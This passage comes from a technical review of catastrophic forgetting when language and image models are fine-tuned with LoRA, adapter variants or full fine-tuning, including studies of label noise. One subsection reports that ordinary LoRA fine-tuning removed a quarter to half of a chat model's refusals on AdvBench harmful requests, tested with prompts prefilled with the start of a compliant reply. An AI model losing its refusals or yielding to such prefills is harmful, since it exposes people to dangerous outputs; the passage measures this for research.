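Forgetting was measured by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on a set of Wikipedia articles. Accuracy can miss changes in a model's predictions. In one test on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the two models gave the same answer to just 67.2% of the questions.

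However, this measure rises whenever the model's predictions change, including when a wrong prediction becomes right, so it is closer to a measure of drift than of lost ability. Its close connection with learning is therefore less surprising, because a model can't learn new text without changing some of its predictions.

The connection was close to a straight line:

forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

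The fine-tuning loss is the model's average error in predicting the new data, so a lower loss means the model has learned more. The constant c was about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so reducing the loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by about 0.17 and 0.11 respectively. Across all six ranks, the line accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles.

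Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters P and the number of update steps N:

forgetting = F − D × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are constants fitted to each dataset. Raising P or N shrinks the bracket, so forgetting climbs towards the ceiling F, more and more slowly. With the constants for OpenOrca, the formula gives these values:

| Rank | Trained parameters | Steps | Forgetting |
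|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 million | 130 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 20 million | 260 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 640 million | 260 | 0.92 |

Doubling the number of steps added about as much forgetting as training 32 times as many parameters. The constants for the news articles give nearly the same result. By this measure, a small rank therefore protects only weakly against forgetting, and a somewhat longer run can cancel the benefit.

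Early stopping does not improve the trade-off between learning and forgetting, because a model stopped halfway has forgotten less but also learned less, and it stays on the same straight line. Lowering the rank also moves the model along that line. This does not contradict the Tülu result, because the later epochs there added forgetting without adding skill, while in Kalajdzievski's runs the training that early stopping would have cut was still useful.

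Kalajdzievski tested full fine-tuning on OpenOrca and found that it learned and forgot much like LoRA at a rank of 2,500, so it fitted the line. But training only the top three layers caused more forgetting than the line predicted, and so did IA3, an adapter that trains about a million parameters. Across all the additional runs, the line accounted for only 18.5% of the variation. The choice of method can evidently change the tradeoff, although changing LoRA's rank barely did.

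This is hard to reconcile with LoRA's large advantage in the code instruction experiment. The number of passes through the training data may explain the difference. Kalajdzievski trained on each example once, whereas Biderman and colleagues found LoRA's large advantage after four to eight passes through the same data. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of Python, mostly or entirely without repetition, the gap at equal programming skill was under 2 points. The two studies also measured learning and forgetting differently, so repetition may not be the whole reason.

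### Loss of safety training

A model can also forget to refuse harmful requests. Kalajdzievski tested the original chat model and the two models trained at rank 8, the smallest rank in the study, on 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and read their replies. In the published examples, the prompt contained the start of a compliant reply, which makes refusing harder.

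The original model refused 32 of the 50 requests, the model trained on news articles refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything that the original had accepted, so training on news articles removed a quarter of the original refusals and training on OpenOrca removed half.

These fractions are rough because they come from 50 requests and one model per dataset. But LoRA at a low rank clearly did not preserve the safety training, even though neither dataset was chosen to undermine it. Training on news articles hurt performance on science questions more than training on OpenOrca did, but OpenOrca weakened refusals more. Kalajdzievski suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to follow harmful ones. Testing only general knowledge after fine-tuning would have missed the larger loss in refusals.

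### Six adapter methods compared in 2026

Both 2024 studies used a model that is now old, and neither repeated its training runs to measure how much the results varied. Since then, researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, October 2026) compared plain LoRA with five alternatives on newer models, using three random seeds and choosing the learning rate separately for each method.

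Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components that can be ranked by size. Of the alternatives, PiSSA starts its adapter from the largest components of the original matrix and trains those, while MiLoRA starts from the smallest. DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. OFT and HRA rotate or reflect the weights, which should leave the sizes of the components unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and trained an image generator on pictures of a cat. For the language models, they measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on 200 Wikipedia documents. For each method, they used the learning rate that gave the best result on held-out data from the target task.

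LoRA forgot least in 9 of the 12 settings: four of the six mathematics settings, both coding settings and three of the four image settings. When Li and colleagues chose each learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still forgot least in 8 of the 12.

Its target scores were competitive, so it did not win simply by learning nothing. For Llama 3.1 trained on code, the results for three of the methods were:

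| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with stricter tests than the originals. PiSSA did best on one set and worst of the three adapters on the other. Its prediction error rose four times as much as LoRA's, though all the rises are small in absolute terms. LoRA's corresponds to a fall of about 1% in the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token, and PiSSA's to a fall of about 4%.

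Li and colleagues compared all six methods at the same adapter size and learning rate. PiSSA forgot the most in all 29 mathematics comparisons, all 10 coding comparisons, and 21 of the 32 image comparisons. Using a shared learning rate puts PiSSA at some disadvantage, because it did best at a lower rate than LoRA in six of the eight language settings. But PiSSA still forgot the most in both coding settings and half of the mathematics settings when each method used the learning rate chosen for it.

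Choosing settings by target accuracy alone can lose most of LoRA's advantage without any visible sign. For the smallest Qwen adapter, the selection procedure picked the highest learning rate available, and LoRA forgot more than any other method. For the next size up, it picked a rate one hundredth as high. The two models had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, 83.1% and 83.2%, but the first had forgotten about twelve times as much.

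The results of Li and colleagues support choosing plain LoRA over its newer variants when retention matters. Their study did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning does.

Forgetting may come more from changes in the directions of each matrix's largest components than from changes in the smaller ones. For every method, restoring the largest third of the components to their original directions after training, and keeping the rest as trained, reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring the middle or smallest third. This fits PiSSA's poor record, since PiSSA trains the largest components directly. OFT and HRA, which are designed to keep the components' sizes fixed, had no consistent advantage, so preserving the sizes alone does not seem to be enough.

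Restoring those components could serve as a repair for some models but not others. In the largest Qwen adapter for mathematics, it removed about two thirds of LoRA's forgetting and lowered accuracy by one point. In Llama 3.1, which had forgotten over ten times as much, it removed about half of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 27 points. Much of what Llama had learned was in the same components as the damage.

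## Experiments in which LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning

LoRA forgot clearly less than full fine-tuning when Llama 2 learned from code instructions, but in experiments with translation, sentence classification and images, it forgot as much or more. None of these experiments added wrong labels, so they measure only the forgetting that occurs without added label noise. They also help identify the settings that can erase LoRA's advantage.

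### Translation between languages

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate between some pairs of languages and tested them on other pairs. The smaller training dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The larger one had 54 million between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog. Some tests used languages absent from the training data, such as Hebrew or Indonesian. Others used new combinations of the training languages, such as German to Czech, which had each been paired only with English.

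Liu and Niehues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 7B, using rank-8 adapters on all the linear layers. The two methods caused comparable forgetting on both datasets. The result on the smaller dataset is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because neither method caused much forgetting there. The larger dataset is a better test, but the paper presents the comparison as scatter plots with one point per language pair, so a modest difference could be hard to see. LoRA was also trained at five times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, which became unstable at the higher rate. LoRA might have caused less forgetting at a lower learning rate.

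They trained Llama 3 8B only with LoRA, and their results show what the model lost. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

| Llama 3 8B, smaller dataset | Trained pairs (COMET) | New combinations (COMET) | New combinations answered in the right language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.9 | 63.8 | 85.1 |
| LoRA, instructions in English | 81.4 | 57.2 | 22.1 |
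| LoRA, instructions in the target language | 81.7 | 70.9 | 82.0 |

After ordinary LoRA training, the model usually answered in the wrong language when given new language pairs. Every training example translated to or from English, so the model could learn that German input calls for English output. Writing the training instructions in the target language prevented most of this, which suggests that the model could still translate but had mainly lost control over its output language. Even a rank-8 adapter learned a false general rule from a regularity in correctly labeled data. Weak labels could teach a false rule in the same way.

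Liu and Niehues suggest that LoRA forgot as much as full fine-tuning because translation requires only a small change from a model that already translates well, whereas code and mathematics require a larger one. The earlier Llama 2 results partly fit this explanation, since LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code instructions but no less on mathematics web pages. But the size of the change is probably only part of the explanation. LoRA forgot only slightly less in pretraining on Python, which also took the model far from prose, and Llama 3 forgot a good deal while being trained on a task it could already do.

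### Directions that LoRA adds to the weights

Another possible cause is the way LoRA changes a weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined their own versions of RoBERTa-base and the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained.

A weight matrix is a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each component multiplies the part of the input that lies along its input direction by its strength, and adds the result to the output along its output direction. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the strengths are its singular values.

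To find what training had added, Shuttleworth and colleagues followed four steps:

1. Split the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix into their components.
2. Take the ten strongest components of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare the direction of each one with every direction in the original matrix, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).
4. If even the closest match falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, count the component as an "intruder dimension".

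A new direction can differ from every original direction, even though the originals together span the whole space, because it can be an even mixture of them. With 4,096 original directions, an even mixture has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each.

In Llama 2, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest components. A LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none. Full fine-tuning seems to adjust the existing strong components slightly, whereas low-rank LoRA puts much of its change into a few new ones.

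Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the intruders cause forgetting. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix and reduced its strength without any further training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

Here ΔW is the change that LoRA made, u and v are the intruder's directions, and σ is its strength. λ is the fraction of that strength that is kept, so 1 changes nothing and 0 removes the intruder. The results below are for λ = 0.3. Forgetting is the rise in prediction error on text like the pretraining data. Both columns give relative changes.

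| Model and training data | LoRA rank | Target accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2, code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Llama 2, code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |

In most cases, weakening the intruder dimension reduced forgetting much more than it reduced performance on the new task. A milder reduction often had almost no effect on that performance. In the RoBERTa model, keeping 70% of the intruder dimension's strength removed a third of the forgetting with no measurable loss of accuracy.

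This is good evidence that the intruders cause part of the forgetting, but weaker evidence that they are more harmful than the rest of LoRA's change. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened an original component of similar strength. This increased forgetting, as expected, because the model uses its original components to predict ordinary text. Shrinking the whole adapter by a comparable amount would be a stricter control, since that should also reduce forgetting.

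### More forgetting at the same accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA could forget either less or more than full fine-tuning. When they trained RoBERTa separately on six classification tasks, LoRA forgot less on every task. This was not because LoRA learned less, since both methods reached similar accuracy.

Whether LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. Rank-8 LoRA models trained on MNLI at several rates reached similar accuracy after five epochs, but those trained at higher rates had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

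Forgetting also depended on the constant α, which scales LoRA's correction by α/r, where r is the rank. Setting α to twice the rank keeps this multiplier at 2, while fixing α at 8 lowers it from 1 at rank 8 to 1/8 at rank 64. Despite the smaller multiplier, high-rank models with α fixed at 8 forgot much more than those with α set to twice the rank, at about the same target accuracy. The models with α fixed at 8 also had changes concentrated in fewer directions, so they behaved more like low-rank models.

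LoRA did worst when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the model's weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at every rank, and it forgot most at the lowest ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated.

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment, LoRA learned its tasks about as well as full fine-tuning did, whereas in Pandey's BERT experiment LoRA forgot almost nothing but also barely learned its tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained a new output layer for each task before testing the model on it, so a mismatched old layer could not inflate the measured forgetting of full fine-tuning.

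This is a reason for the company with the emails to keep its department and complaints adapters separate, instead of merging one into the model before training the other.

### The output layer

A generative model's output layer has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting in its experiments to the rows for tokens that rarely or never appear in the new data.

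At each position in the training text, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. If a token never occurs in the new data, training only ever lowers its score. Each push is tiny, but the usual optimiser, Adam, enlarges it. Adam's step is

learning rate × m/(√v + ε)

where m is the average recent gradient (the direction and size of the push), √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 0.00000001. When the pushes always go the same way, m and √v are about equal, so the step is nearly full size however weak the push. For a gradient of 0.00000005, the fraction is 5/6, or 83% of a full step. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts it to 0.05%. Tokens that do occur have larger gradients, so the same change slows them less.

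Han and colleagues first tested this with full fine-tuning by training six models on 40 million tokens of Korean. In five of them, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the inner layers removed at most 12%. The sixth model lost most of its old ability at the learning rate they used, and freezing helped only after they lowered the rate.

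These experiments measured forgetting as a rise in loss, in nats. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and the nat is its unit when the logarithm is natural. A rise of 0.121 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^−0.121 = 0.89, a fall of 11%. A rise of 0.629 nats means a fall of 47%, and a rise of 2.82 nats means a fall of 94%.

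The table shows their results for LoRA at rank 16 on Qwen2.5 0.5B, averaged over three seeds. Forgetting is the rise in loss on English text and code, and learning is the fall in loss on Korean.

| Training on Korean | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) | Learning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.629 | 0.376 |
| LoRA, output layer frozen | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| LoRA, output layer trained | 0.001 | 2.820 | 0.194 |
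| LoRA, output layer trained with larger ε | 0.001 | 0.252 | 0.266 |

Training the output layer as well made LoRA forget 23 times as much. It then forgot over four times as much as full fine-tuning, but LoRA's learning rate was ten times as high, so that gap mixes the effects of the method and the rate. Han and colleagues therefore compare only the three adapter runs with one another, since these share a learning rate and the difference between them comes from how the output layer was treated.

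Qwen uses the same table of weights for its input and output tokens, so training its output layer also split that table in two. But TinyLlama keeps the tables separate, and training its output layer still multiplied forgetting by about 16, from 0.062 to 1.018 nats.

Han and colleagues froze TinyLlama's output layer and trained everything else without an adapter, at LoRA's high learning rate. Forgetting reached 5.1 nats and the model got worse at Korean, so the low-rank restriction, and not just the frozen output layer, evidently made that rate tolerable for LoRA. At a lower learning rate of 0.00003, however, full fine-tuning of Qwen was competitive with LoRA. It forgot slightly more (0.137 nats) and learned considerably more (0.319 nats). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, but it is reasonable for a company choosing between complete training recipes.

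LoRA setups normally leave the output layer frozen, and these results are a strong reason to keep it frozen when the new data use a different vocabulary. The benefit may be smaller for ordinary English emails. When Han and colleagues tuned models on Alpaca's English instructions, freezing the output layer removed only 0.3% to 2.7% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output tables. But if the company trains its model to answer only "complaint" or "other", almost every token in the vocabulary is missing from the answers, so the same mechanism might matter even for English, although none of these experiments tested such short answers.

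### Versions of LoRA designed to forget less

Several groups have tried to improve LoRA's retention directly. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, added a penalty based on the Laplace approximation, a way of estimating how precisely data determine each weight. Before fine-tuning, they ran a little text resembling the old material through the model and measured how sensitive its predictions were to each adapter weight. During fine-tuning, they penalised movement away from the starting values:

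penalty = λ × the sum of sensitivity × (change in weight)²

The method applies the idea behind elastic weight consolidation only to the adapter. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on GSM8K at rank 16 with three seeds, and retention was measured on the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used.

| Method | Retained score (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Laplace penalty, set to favour retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
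| Laplace penalty, set to favour learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weights, favouring retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty on all weights, favouring learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The Laplace penalty retained 4 points more than plain LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics, a difference within the variation between seeds. However, a light penalty that treated all weights equally retained 2.4 points more than plain LoRA with no loss in mathematics, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the sensitivity estimates. The estimates helped most when the penalty was strong, because a strong equal penalty also blocked learning. The text used for the estimates came from the same three datasets as the retention tests, which probably favoured the method, but using text from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three.

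Another approach is to change which components the adapter starts from. PiSSA starts from the largest and MiLoRA from the smallest. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tried those in the middle. They fine-tuned an image classifier on eleven datasets, with four runs each, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the images it had originally learned.

Plain LoRA lost an average of 8.8 points, compared with 7.1 for full fine-tuning, and forgot more on nine of the eleven datasets. Starting from middle components reduced the average loss to 2.6 points, with slightly higher accuracy on the new tasks than plain LoRA (89.2% against 88.6%). PiSSA lost 6.5 points. Quercia and colleagues found that training either the largest or the smallest components also disturbed the single largest one, even though MiLoRA is supposed to leave it unchanged.

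The benefit for retention was less clear in Llama 2. After training on mathematics, the best setting for the middle components scored 43.0%, with a forgetting measure of 3.61 (lower is better). MiLoRA with its recommended settings did worse on both, at 40.2% and 4.27. But DoRA, which behaved almost exactly like plain LoRA on the images, learned less (39.6%) and forgot slightly less (3.29) than the middle components.

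Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, trained LoRA adapters to use more of their rank. They measured this with effective rank, which is higher when an update's strength is spread more evenly over its directions. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, but a 90%/10% split gives about 1.4. After ordinary training, a LoRA adapter of rank 896 had an effective rank of 361, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards a more even spread.

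In this experiment, Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa, with one matrix adapted in each layer. The scores below are perplexities (e raised to the loss in nats), so lower is better.

| Method | Training mixture | Wiki text |
|---|---|---|
| Training the same matrices directly | 5.64 | 16.56 |
| Plain LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
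| LoRA with the effective-rank term | 4.53 | 14.65 |

Adapters that learned very little scored 13.0 to 13.2 on the wiki text, so the original model was probably near 13. If so, the new term removed about three quarters of LoRA's forgetting, and the model also learned slightly more. On a test of code, training the matrices directly preserved more than either LoRA version did, but direct training was run only once.

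Rank 896 is the maximum possible for these matrices, so plain LoRA had no low-rank restriction here. It still did worse on the wiki text than direct training, so how LoRA updates the weights can itself affect forgetting.

The result also complicates the account of intruder dimensions. Adapters with and without the new term had nearly the same share of their strength in directions unlike the original ones (97% and 96%), yet one forgot far less. Both findings can be right, because Sawada and Goyal measured a share of total strength, while Shuttleworth and colleagues counted directions among the ten strongest. But forgetting evidently depends on more than the presence of new directions, and how evenly the change spreads across them may matter more.

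### Which settings decide the outcome

The learning rate can affect forgetting more than the choice of method does. When Han and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on code, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 increased forgetting from 0.080 to 0.325 nats. Their selection procedure had already found the lower rate to be the best, or tied for best, for learning code. An experimenter who ran full fine-tuning at the higher rate could easily conclude that LoRA protects the model, when a lower rate would have given much of the same protection. A fair comparison requires training with each method at several rates and testing the model's earlier abilities at every one.

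How much a model forgets depends partly on how different the new data is from the old. Han and colleagues estimated this difference before training by calculating, for each new dataset, what share of the old test text consists of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia, the share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. The learning rates differed, but Korean still caused about twice as much forgetting as code at the same rate. Within each model, the share predicted the order of the datasets by forgetting, but not how much the model would forget.

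A lower rank does not reliably reduce forgetting. It did when Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 on one dataset, but the lowest ranks caused the most forgetting when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks with merged adapters. The choice of layers had the largest single effect in these experiments, because training the output layer turned an adapter that forgot little into one that forgot far more than full fine-tuning. Two teams that both report using "LoRA at rank 16" can therefore see very different amounts of forgetting.

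## Direct tests of whether wrong labels increase forgetting

Learning rate, training length and the kind of new data all affect how much a model forgets. Testing whether wrong labels increase forgetting therefore requires changing only the labels, and few studies have done this. The first direct tests used small image classifiers without adapters. The evidence for language models is even more limited, consisting of one small comparison between correct and wrong labels and several studies that each lack something needed to answer the question.

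### A noisy stream of images

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They split each dataset into five tasks of two classes each and trained the network on one task after another. Before training, they replaced up to 60% of the labels with random wrong ones.

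To limit forgetting, they used replay, in which the network trains on a small store of earlier examples while it learns new ones. The store held 300 digits or 500 photographs, picked at random from all the training examples so far.

After each task, Kim and colleagues tested the network on the first one again. On MNIST, accuracy on the first task fell more sharply at higher noise rates. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed early at every noise rate. They concluded that noisy labels accelerate forgetting, and attributed this to the stored examples that the network replays to retain old tasks. A random sample from a stream with 60% wrong labels will also have about 60% wrong labels, so replaying it trains the network on errors about the task it is meant to preserve.

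The first task's labels were noisy too, however. A network that learned the first task badly would also score badly on it later, even if it forgot nothing. The accuracies after all five tasks help to separate poor learning from forgetting:

| MNIST, accuracy on all ten digits (%) | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all the data at once | 94.5 | 90.5 | 79.8 |
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 19.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
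| Tasks in turn, plain replay | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 |
| New network trained on the store alone (GDumb) | 70.0 | 51.5 | 36.0 |
| New network trained on a cleaned store alone | 80.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| Self-Purified Replay | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 |

When noise rose from 20% to 60%, plain replay lost 31 points, while training on all the data at once lost only 15. The extra 16 points could reflect forgetting caused by the noise, but GDumb lost 34 points and can't forget in this sense. It fills the store, then trains a new network on the stored examples alone, so no later task overwrites an earlier one. Training on only 300 badly labelled digits is therefore enough to produce a drop of this size. Kim and colleagues are probably right that the store is the problem, but their results don't establish that wrong labels erase what a network has already learned.

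On CIFAR-10, plain replay scored between 16.8% and 19.6%, about the same as no replay. A network that remembered only the last two of ten classes could score at most 20%, so label noise could add little to the forgetting that had already occurred.

The noise also crossed task boundaries, because a wrong label could be any of the ten classes and the network used the same ten outputs throughout. In later tasks, either images from the first task reappeared with new labels, or new images carried the first task's labels. Either would directly teach the network something false about the first task. This makes the experiment harsher than the company's situation, where a wrong "complaint" label does not assign the email to a department.

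### Cleaning the store

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Self-Purified Replay, holds new examples back until it has checked them. A network first trains on the images without their labels, learning to recognise two altered copies of the same image as alike. The method then compares the images that share a label, keeps those that resemble many of the others, and treats the outliers as probably mislabelled.

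On MNIST with 60% noise, the filter removed 93% of the wrong labels from the store, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 84.8%. A new network trained on the cleaned store alone reached 77.4%, so most of the gain came from having better examples. The filter was less effective on CIFAR-10, where it caught 54% of the wrong labels at the same noise rate. When every MNIST label was correct, the filter lowered the method's score from 88.9% to 85.5%.

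Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, used forgetting to find wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and, during the second task, switched replay on and off in alternate epochs. When replay stopped, error on first-task examples stayed low for those with correct labels but rose sharply for the mislabelled ones. With continuous replay, the two groups became indistinguishable.

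Their method uses this gap to decide which examples to keep. After each epoch without replay, it restores the network to its earlier state so that the deliberate forgetting does no lasting damage. It was on average 4.7 points more accurate than existing methods that judge examples by their error alone.

So a network can forget memorised mistakes faster than correct knowledge, and some forgetting of a noisy task is beneficial. An experimenter who measured forgetting on the noisy training labels would count the loss of these mistakes as damage. Testing on correctly labelled examples avoids this.

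### Correct labels first, wrong labels second

A cleaner experiment would start with a model that has learned task A from correct labels. The experimenter would train two copies of it on task B with the same examples, learning rate and number of steps, but some of the labels for one copy would be wrong. Because both copies started with the same knowledge of A, any consistent difference in their performance on A would come from the labels in B.

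Training a third copy for the same number of steps on only the correctly labelled part of B would help show whether the damage comes from the wrong labels or from having fewer correct ones.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, come close to this design. They trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and gave each task its own output layer, so wrong labels could not interfere through a shared one. Their main analysis reverses the order, with a noisy first task and clean later ones, but in an additional experiment they put 50% noise into the second task. A network trained with elastic weight consolidation had a forgetting rate of 10.80% on the first task. Adding their method, ErrorEraser, reduced this to 1.45%.

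ErrorEraser learns how the network represents typical examples of each class and flags the least typical examples as probable errors. It trains the network to assign these to an invented class, then deletes that class.

Cao and colleagues attribute the 10.80% forgetting to the noise, but they compared the network with and without ErrorEraser and did not compare a noisy second task with a clean one. Over the whole CIFAR-10 sequence, forgetting under elastic weight consolidation was 14.5 points with clean labels, but only 3.4 points with 50% noise and ErrorEraser added. ErrorEraser evidently also reduces forgetting that has nothing to do with wrong labels, so the fall from 10.80% to 1.45% does not measure how much forgetting the wrong labels caused.

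Their other results compare clean and noisy sequences but don't isolate noise in a later task. The table gives forgetting in points, with final average accuracy in brackets. MAS is another method that penalises changes to important weights, and HAT reserves parts of the network for each task.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 14.5 (74.9) | 17.4 (73.5) | 16.2 (71.7) | 12.1 (69.5) |
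| MAS | 12.0 (74.7) | 14.4 (72.8) | 10.3 (69.3) | 8.6 (69.7) |
| HAT | 15.0 (74.8) | 0.03 (51.0) | 0.01 (51.3) | 1.3 (54.6) |

Once 10% of the labels were wrong, HAT's accuracy fell to 51%, barely above guessing on two-class tasks. It therefore had little to forget, which is why it appears to have almost stopped forgetting. Cao and colleagues give the same explanation for the lower forgetting at high noise rates in general.

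The 10% column is more informative because elastic weight consolidation and MAS still learned their tasks nearly as well as with clean labels, but both forgot between 2 and 3 points more. This is the study's best evidence that noise increases forgetting, though it is not strong.

With clean labels, elastic weight consolidation averaged 71.2% accuracy just after each task and 74.9% at the end, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula would count as a gain. Cao and colleagues use a different formula that also averages over the tests in between, but a loss of 14.5 points is still hard to reconcile with those accuracies.

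### Mislabelled Amazon reviews

The only known direct comparison in a language model is a side experiment by Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, which mainly studies how training on one dataset affects performance on others. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 examples from each dataset, using rank-64 LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers were correct.

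One dataset consisted of Amazon reviews rated from one to five stars. Krishna and colleagues trained one adapter on the correct ratings and another on deliberately wrong ones, then tested both on Flipkart product reviews, IMDB film reviews and GSM8K arithmetic problems. The last row below comes from their main experiment, which also included an adapter trained on correct Amazon ratings.

| Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy (%) | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
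|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.55 | 51.45 | 9.78 |
| Label experiment, correct ratings | 15.85 | 48.65 | 3.34 |
| Label experiment, wrong ratings | 16.75 | 48.80 | 4.02 |
| Main experiment, correct ratings | 39.95 | 69.05 | 12.97 |

Taken alone, the two middle rows suggest that wrong labels do not harm other abilities. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model may learn useful structure from the reviews even when the ratings are wrong, or that the mislabelling happened to create patterns that helped on other tasks.

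The scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. IMDB reviews are either positive or negative, so both adapters scored about as well as guessing would. The model was already close to that level before fine-tuning, so it had no measurable ability for the wrong labels to damage. On Flipkart, always answering "positive" would have scored 81%. Scores near 16% suggest that both adapters no longer answered in the required format or were strongly biased towards the wrong class.

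GSM8K is the only one of the three tests that could show damage to a different kind of skill. Its test set has 1,319 problems, so the adapters solved 44 and 53 of them, a difference well within chance. If wrong ratings had destroyed a quarter of the remaining ability, the loss would have been only 11 problems, also too few to distinguish from chance.

The two adapters trained on correct ratings also had opposite effects, with one raising the GSM8K score above its starting point and the other cutting it by two thirds. Something other than the labels must have differed between the two experiments and had a far larger effect than any difference between correct and wrong ratings.

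Krishna and colleagues don't state what share of the ratings they changed or how they chose the wrong ones. Both details matter because a consistent reversal, such as changing five stars to one, would be much easier to learn than random ratings. They also don't report a score on Amazon reviews for the adapter trained on wrong labels, so we can't tell how much of the false labelling it learned.

The adapter trained on correct ratings lost as much arithmetic ability as the one trained on wrong ratings, so in that pair of runs most of the damage came from the fine-tuning itself.

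### Unfamiliar facts in a LoRA adapter

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* has better measurements of earlier abilities, though it studies true but unfamiliar facts. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and put each one to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several different prompts. The model always answered 2,732 questions correctly, sometimes answered 3,931 correctly, and never answered the other 14,373 correctly.

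Pletenev and colleagues then trained adapters on 1 to 3,000 of the facts the model never got right. The adapters had rank 1, the smallest possible, and changed only the feed-forward layers. Training lasted ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. They then tested the model on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA scores below are from the version in which the model picks the one true answer from several options.

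| New facts learned | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 57.9 | 29.4 |

The model learned at least 98% of the new facts in each of these runs, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the low scores. With 3,000 facts, it lost almost 10 points on MMLU, or nearly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Even the lowest possible rank did not prevent this loss. In a test with another model, Mistral 7B, scores also fell as the number of new facts grew.

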